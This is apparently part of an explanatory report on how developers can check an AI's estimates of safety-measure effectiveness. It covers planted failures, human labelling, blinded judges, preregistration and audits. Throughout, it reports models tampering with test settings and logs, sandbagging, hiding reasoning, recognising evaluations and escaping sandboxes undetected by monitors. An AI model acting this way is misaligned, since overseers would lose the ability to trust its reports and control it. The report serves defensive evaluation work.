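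An honest and competent model can still report a wrong effectiveness estimate if the test settings were altered. Suppose a filter stops 80% of attacks, but an agent under test has changed the settings so that the results show 95%. A second model that reads the results accurately would report 95%. Comparing its report with the results would not reveal the error, because both figures would be 95%, so a developer also needs to know that nothing under test could change how the test ran or how the grader scored it.

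### How well can current models deceive?

The usual reply to these worries is that current models show little capacity for sustained covert deception. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic and AISI. In Anthropic's April 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview (summarised in *Section 4b*), the model succeeded at covert side tasks only about 4% to 5% of the time and kept a secret under long questioning about 15% of the time. If a deceptive model in the worked example gave itself away at the corresponding rate of about 85%, a reassuring estimate that held up under such questioning would leave a risk of about 10%, close to the 9% for an honest model.

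AISI's December results also suggest that models find long deceptions hard to sustain. Researchers told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning, and 凤凰网 reports that even recent models struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Monitors also caught nearly all the sandbox escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI concludes that monitoring is still useful, particularly against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning. OpenAI's agents have tried to tamper with their own logs, but they were open about it in their reasoning, and METR found no evidence that any had successfully tampered with that reasoning.

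AISI's December 2025 report found that models could sometimes underperform on purpose when told to, but found no evidence that they did so spontaneously (cited in CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?*, 2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, tentatively agrees with the company's rating of misalignment risk as low, though the incidents in cybersecurity tests have made Anthropic itself less certain.

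If this evidence put the chance that the model is a capable deceiver at 2%, the risk in the worked example would be 9.3% after a reassuring estimate, compared with 8.7% if the model were certain to be honest. The developer would then gain much more from reducing the model's honest mistakes than from worrying about lies.

The evidence is getting weaker as models improve, though. In AISI's least protected simulated sandbox, with a monitor that read only the model's actions, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. According to 凤凰网, the 45% excludes refusals, which made up 64% of the model's runs, so undetected escapes were about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. A newer model that AISI calls DERWENT escaped undetected in 32% of attempts, so the rise has not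 been steady.

Models can also do more of their thinking without writing it down. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Deciding to round a failure rate down is much easier than solving those problems, so a monitor that reads the chain of thought might find no trace of the decision.

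A false estimate also takes far less deception than most of these tests measure. A model has to carry out many actions without raising an alarm to escape from a sandbox, but it may only need to report a 2% failure rate when it believes the rate is 6% to mislead a developer about a filter. The difficulty of hiding a long plan is little protection against a single false number.

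## How can an AI's estimate be checked before anyone relies on it?

A developer can check a model's estimate without knowing whether the model is honest, by comparing it with results the model couldn't influence. The two most useful checks are planting known failures and having people label a random sample of cases, including ones the model judged acceptable. Other checks catch bias, weaknesses that appear only in live use, and changes since the last test. An estimate that passes these checks can be the main evidence for choosing which cases people read, or for comparing two safety measures that differ greatly. It shouldn't be the main evidence for an absolute rate of harm or for approving a release.

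### Recording the estimate first

Before running a test, the developer should write down the model's estimate, the attacks it covers, what counts as harm, and the score at which the judge raises a flag. Otherwise, anyone can make a wrong estimate look right afterwards by dropping some attacks or moving the threshold. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a guide based on the company's own experience, explains that "safer than its predecessor" means that a model scored better on a set of tests someone built, and that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". An estimate that a filter stops 95% of attacks therefore means little unless it specifies which attacks.

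*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a strict form of preregistration, in which evaluators write and approve the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they start work with the model. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU.

Anthropic did something similar for an automated system that searches for jailbreaks. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 for the system to match everything the participants in its bug bounty could find. (A bug bounty pays outsiders to report weaknesses.) It also stated in advance that it would compare the two sets of findings. It ran the comparison on bounties held between April and September, and declared the goal met in October. Naming the comparison early stopped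 Anthropic from choosing an easier one later. But its criterion was whether the system's findings were "more substantial in aggregate", which leaves a lot to decide after the results are in. Requiring the system to find a stated share of the participants' jailbreaks would have left less to decide.

A judge also has to be tested on different cases from the ones used to adjust it. The International Network calls mixing the two one of the most common and consequential mistakes in tests of what models can do. Suppose a team tries twelve wordings of a judge's instructions on the same 200 harmful cases, and every wording has a true catch rate of 75%. If their errors are independent, the best of the twelve will appear to catch about 80%, just by luck. On a fresh set of cases, that wording would be expected to catch about 75%.

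### Planting known failures

A planted failure is a harmful output or action that the developer inserts into the material a judge or monitor reads. The developer knows the right answer, so it can see each miss. Anthropic tested a classifier for conversations about nuclear technology this way, using synthetic conversations. The classifier cleared all the harmless ones and caught almost 95% of the concerning ones. Even if a test finds no false alarms in 150 harmless cases, for example, the 3/n rule would allow a true false-alarm rate of up to 2%, or 20,000 per million harmless conversations.

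Now suppose a team uses a monitor to read the work of coding agents, and an AI model has estimated that the monitor catches 90% of serious failures. The team plants 200 failures, such as leaked passwords and deleted files, in copies of ordinary sessions. The monitor flags 150 of them, so its sensitivity on these cases is 75%. The 95% interval is roughly:

0.75 ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) = 0.75 ± 0.06

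The test on 200 planted failures gives a range of 69% to 81%, so the model's estimate of 90% was too high for failures of this kind. The test would not have ruled out an estimate of 70% or 80%, because 200 cases are too few to tell them apart. Halving the margin of error from 6 points to 3 would take 800 planted failures.

The interval assumes that the failures are independent. If the team made the 200 cases by rewording 20 originals, and the monitor catches or misses all ten versions of an original together, the interval widens to between 56% and 94%. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published statistical methods for this kind of problem, using models that allow for differences in difficulty between test questions and estimate accuracy beyond the questions in the test.

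### What the team may claim

The team can say that this version of the monitor, at this threshold, flagged 75% of 200 planted failures and would probably flag between 69% and 81% of further failures made in the same way. Yu and colleagues recommend calling such a figure an "observed frequency" rather than a "probability", which can lead readers to apply it beyond the test.

The result doesn't show that 75% of the monitor's flags are correct. That share also depends on how often the monitor flags harmless sessions, so the team has to test it on those too, including some that look suspicious. The result also doesn't show that the monitor prevents 75% of harm, because a flag only prevents harm if someone acts on it in time.

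Above all, the team can't yet say that the monitor catches 75% of real failures. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) describes a similar problem in biology. Testing whether a model can spot errors added to a published laboratory protocol doesn't show whether it can help a user work out why a real experiment failed, though the two skills may overlap.

Planted failures may be easier to catch than real ones. People plant the kinds of failure they already know about, which the monitor's designers often had in mind too. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of 210 safety benchmarks tested only predefined risks, and just two looked for entirely unforeseen ones. A planted failure also tends to be a single clear mistake in an otherwise normal session, whereas a real one may build up over many reasonable-looking steps. And an agent that causes a real failure may explain it away in its reasoning,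 as Claude Mythos 5 did when it insisted that a real system was a simulation. Planted failures can be harder to catch than real ones if the team makes them deliberately subtle, but the team should check that they are.

The difference between planted and real failures can matter far more than the margin of error. Suppose the monitor flagged 60 real failures last month, which people then confirmed. If its sensitivity is 75%, there were 80 real failures and it missed 20. If its sensitivity is anywhere in the interval from 69% to 81%, it missed between 14 and 27. But if it catches only half of real failures, it missed 60. Planting more failures of the same kind would narrow the interval without making it any less likely that the monitor catches only half of real ones.

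A partial remedy is to collect real failures found by other means, such as customer complaints, and count how many the monitor had flagged. There may be only a few, but nobody selected them for being easy to recognise.

### Reading what the monitor passed

People can find the kinds of failure that nobody thought to plant only by reading real cases that the monitor did not flag. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* encourages other developers to review their old transcripts, which is how the company found its models' break-ins.

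The sample should be random, and the people labeling it shouldn't see the monitor's verdicts. If possible, two people should label each case separately, because people often disagree about whether an agent's action was harmful. These labels also provide the sensitivity and specificity used in the correction formula.

A small random sample usually reveals common problems but can easily miss rare ones. Suppose the monitor checked 100,000 sessions last month and flagged 1,060, including the 60 real failures. If it missed 20 others, someone who reads 300 of the remaining 98,940 sessions at random has about a 6% chance of finding at least one. If it missed 60, the chance is only about 17%. Finding none in the 300 would suggest only that the monitor missed failures in at most about 1% of the unflagged sessions, or nearly 1,000.

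The team can do better by reading suspicious-looking sessions more often and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. If a second scoring method places half of the 20 missed failures among its 1,000 most suspicious unflagged sessions, reading 300 of those would turn up three failures on average, about 50 times as many as reading 300 at random. Each would count as 3.3 failures in the estimate, because the team read only 300 of the 1,000. The team still needs to read some of the other sessions, because the second method may miss failures too.

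### Removing what could sway the judge

A judge may grade differently if it knows who wrote something or what its verdict will decide, so the developer should remove names and any mention of retraining, release or shutdown. When comparing outputs with and without a safety measure, the developer should also shuffle the two sets together and hide which is which, because a judge that expects the measure to work may otherwise favor the outputs produced with it.

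Some information can't be hidden from the judge, such as a familiar writing style or the subject of a risk report. In those cases, the developer can measure the effect on its verdicts by giving the judge the same cases under two descriptions, for example once as Claude's work and once as another model's. The developer should also repeat one description unchanged, because some verdicts change between identical runs.

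Judging in a fresh context avoids much of self-attribution bias. Whether to show the monitor the agent's written reasoning is a harder choice. The reasoning can lead a monitor to judge a harmful action harmless, but a monitor that reads only actions can miss a lot, as AISI's escape tests showed. One way to address both risks is to run the monitor once with the reasoning and once without it, then read anything either run flags, though this produces more false alarms.

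### Testing on live work

Fixed examples can hide self-attribution bias, so the team should also test the monitor on recent outputs from the model it will watch.

Live tests also help with models that recognise evaluations. cheema calls the goal "evaluation invariance", meaning a model behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested. The International Network asks evaluators to report any sign that a model has noticed a test, and warns that a model may notice without saying so. A judge could likewise treat known cases more carefully than live ones. Mixing planted failures into the monitor's ordinary queue makes this harder, provided they go only to the monitor and never run on a real system.

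A simpler live test checks whether the safety measure is switched on. If Anthropic had sent its contractor platforms a daily test request that the biological-weapons filters were supposed to block, the first reply would have shown that the filters were off.

### A second model from another developer

Using judges from different developers catches mistakes that models from one family tend to share. It can also help estimate what share of real failures a monitor catches. Suppose people confirm 60 of the failures a monitor flagged in last month's sessions. A second developer's model then reads the same sessions, and people confirm 50 of the failures it flags, including 40 that the monitor had also flagged. If the two models' misses are independent, the monitor catches about 80% of real failures, with a margin of error of about 11 points. That implies a total of about 75 failures. The two models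 found 70 between them, leaving about five that neither found.

This calculation is too optimistic if both models have trouble detecting the same failures. If neither can recognize failures disguised in a certain way, those failures appear in neither list, and the estimated total omits them. The 80% is therefore best treated as an upper estimate. A much lower figure would have been more informative, because shared blind spots could not have produced it.

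### Repeating the checks

An estimate applies to one version of the model, the safety measure, the monitor and the monitor's instructions. Changing any of them can alter which failures occur or how easy they are to recognise. Changes can also come from outside the team, because companies that host models sometimes alter how they run them. The International Network recommends recording the model version, provider and settings, and keeping logs from both the judge and the model under test.

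Reusing planted failures makes a decline easier to detect. Suppose that after an update, the monitor flags 136 of the 200 planted failures, or 68%, down from 75%. If these were 200 new failures, a drop of 7 points could easily have been chance. With the same 200, the team can see that the monitor now misses 20 failures it used to catch and catches 6 it used to miss. A split that uneven would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so the update probably made the monitor worse. But old cases can leak into training data, which would make the monitor look better than it is. The team should therefore keep one set for comparisons and add a new set at each test.

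### Results with and without the measure

A correct prediction about a protected system may reveal little about how well the protection works. If a model correctly predicts that 5% of attacks will succeed with a filter in place, but only 6% succeed without it, the filter stops just one attack in a hundred. The developer should ask the model to predict both rates and measure both.

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, argue more broadly for reporting results both with and without safety measures. A model may pass safety tests only because it lacks dangerous skills, and the tests then show little about whether its safeguards will hold in a more capable successor. Results from the protected version alone don't show how much harm could follow if someone bypasses the safeguards.

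Tests of older models illustrate this. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70% to 75% on a test of potentially dangerous chemistry knowledge. When the researchers turned the questions into realistic requests for help with chemical weapons, GPT-4o complied with 50% of the requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but scored only 45% on the knowledge test. Judged by compliance alone, o1 and Gemini look equally safe, but someone who broke through o1's safeguards would gain access to more knowledge.

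Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions without safety measures, so they used the knowledge test as a substitute. It measures roughly what a model could reveal, but not how often it would comply without safeguards, so they couldn't determine how much the safeguards reduced compliance. That requires running the same requests on both versions, which outsiders can do only if the developer supplies the unprotected one. Bowen and colleagues recommend giving government institutes such access under strict security. Anthropic has done so for American and British government testers, who also received descriptions of its safeguards and could see its classifiers' scores.

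### What official guidance asks for

The International Network gives the most direct official advice on AI judges. It advises evaluators to compare a judge's verdicts with human judgements on a representative sample, check the judge for bias and calibration, and report the uncertainty of the results. It also suggests considering several judges and measuring how well they agree. But its guide mainly covers tests of what models can do, and excludes tests of safeguards and agents and the interpretation of results. Applying the guide to a monitor's catch rate is sensible but goes beyond its stated scope. When harms are rare, a representative sample may contain almost no harmful cases, so a developer also needs planted failures or weighted sampling.

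Other guidance is less specific. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft of voluntary practices that was open for comment until March 2026, acknowledged that consistent practices are only beginning to emerge. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires more and, according to the International Network, asks model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result has internal validity if it reflects what the test was meant to measure rather than a flaw in the test, and external validity if it carries over to real conditions. A developer would struggle to show internal validity if it had never compared its judge with human labels, or external validity if it had tested only on planted failures. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's federal innovation department (ISED), asks evaluators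 to publish enough for others to understand and trust the results.

### Independence

An evaluator can be independent of the developer but still use the developer's AI as a judge. An outside auditor that uses Claude to grade Claude has no financial reason to be lenient, but its results may contain the same errors as Anthropic's own. The International Network advises outside evaluators to consider several judges but doesn't specify that they should come from different developers. AISI argues that independent evaluations can assess safeguards more fully than developers may manage themselves, for example by finding attacks the developer missed.

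In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that independent evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic has begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic could have vetoed an earlier review that Jurkovic and colleagues did for METR, but the reviewers expect different terms in future.

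Access and independence are useful only if the evaluator has a specific claim to test. "Our monitoring is effective" is too vague for an auditor to reject. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and report publicly. In the planted-failure example, an auditor could verify a claim that the monitor catches at least 60% of such failures and reject a claim of 90%, but would need more cases to judge a claim of 80%.

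More companies will soon have outside auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX met with the White House, according to a December 2026 Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The underlying accord is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The January standards could make these audits much more informative by requiring human labels for any failure rate that an AI judge produced.

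### Which uses need which checks

How much checking an estimate needs depends on what happens if it is wrong. When an AI only ranks cases, people read the top ones before anyone acts, so a false alarm wastes only a little time. The self-assessments that Zhang and colleagues describe are good enough for ranking, but not for measuring how common misuse is. An estimate needs more checking when a developer relies on it to approve a release, because there may be no later reader to catch a mistake.

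| Use | Checks it needs | Can the AI's estimate be the main evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting cases for people to review | Planted failures, and a random sample of low-ranked cases | Yes |
| Comparing two safety measures | The same attacks on both, shuffled outputs, human labels from both, and a judge from another developer | Yes, if the difference is large and the judge makes similar errors on both |
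| Stating an absolute rate of harm | Human labels on a random sample that includes unflagged cases, a correction for the judge's errors, live outputs, and a margin of error | No. The human labels are the main evidence, and the AI's verdicts can narrow the margin |
| Approving deployment | All the checks above, an estimate recorded in advance, results with and without the measure, proof that the measure is running, outside review, and new tests after every change | No. It can support the decision, and a specific warning from the AI is a reason to delay until someone has investigated |
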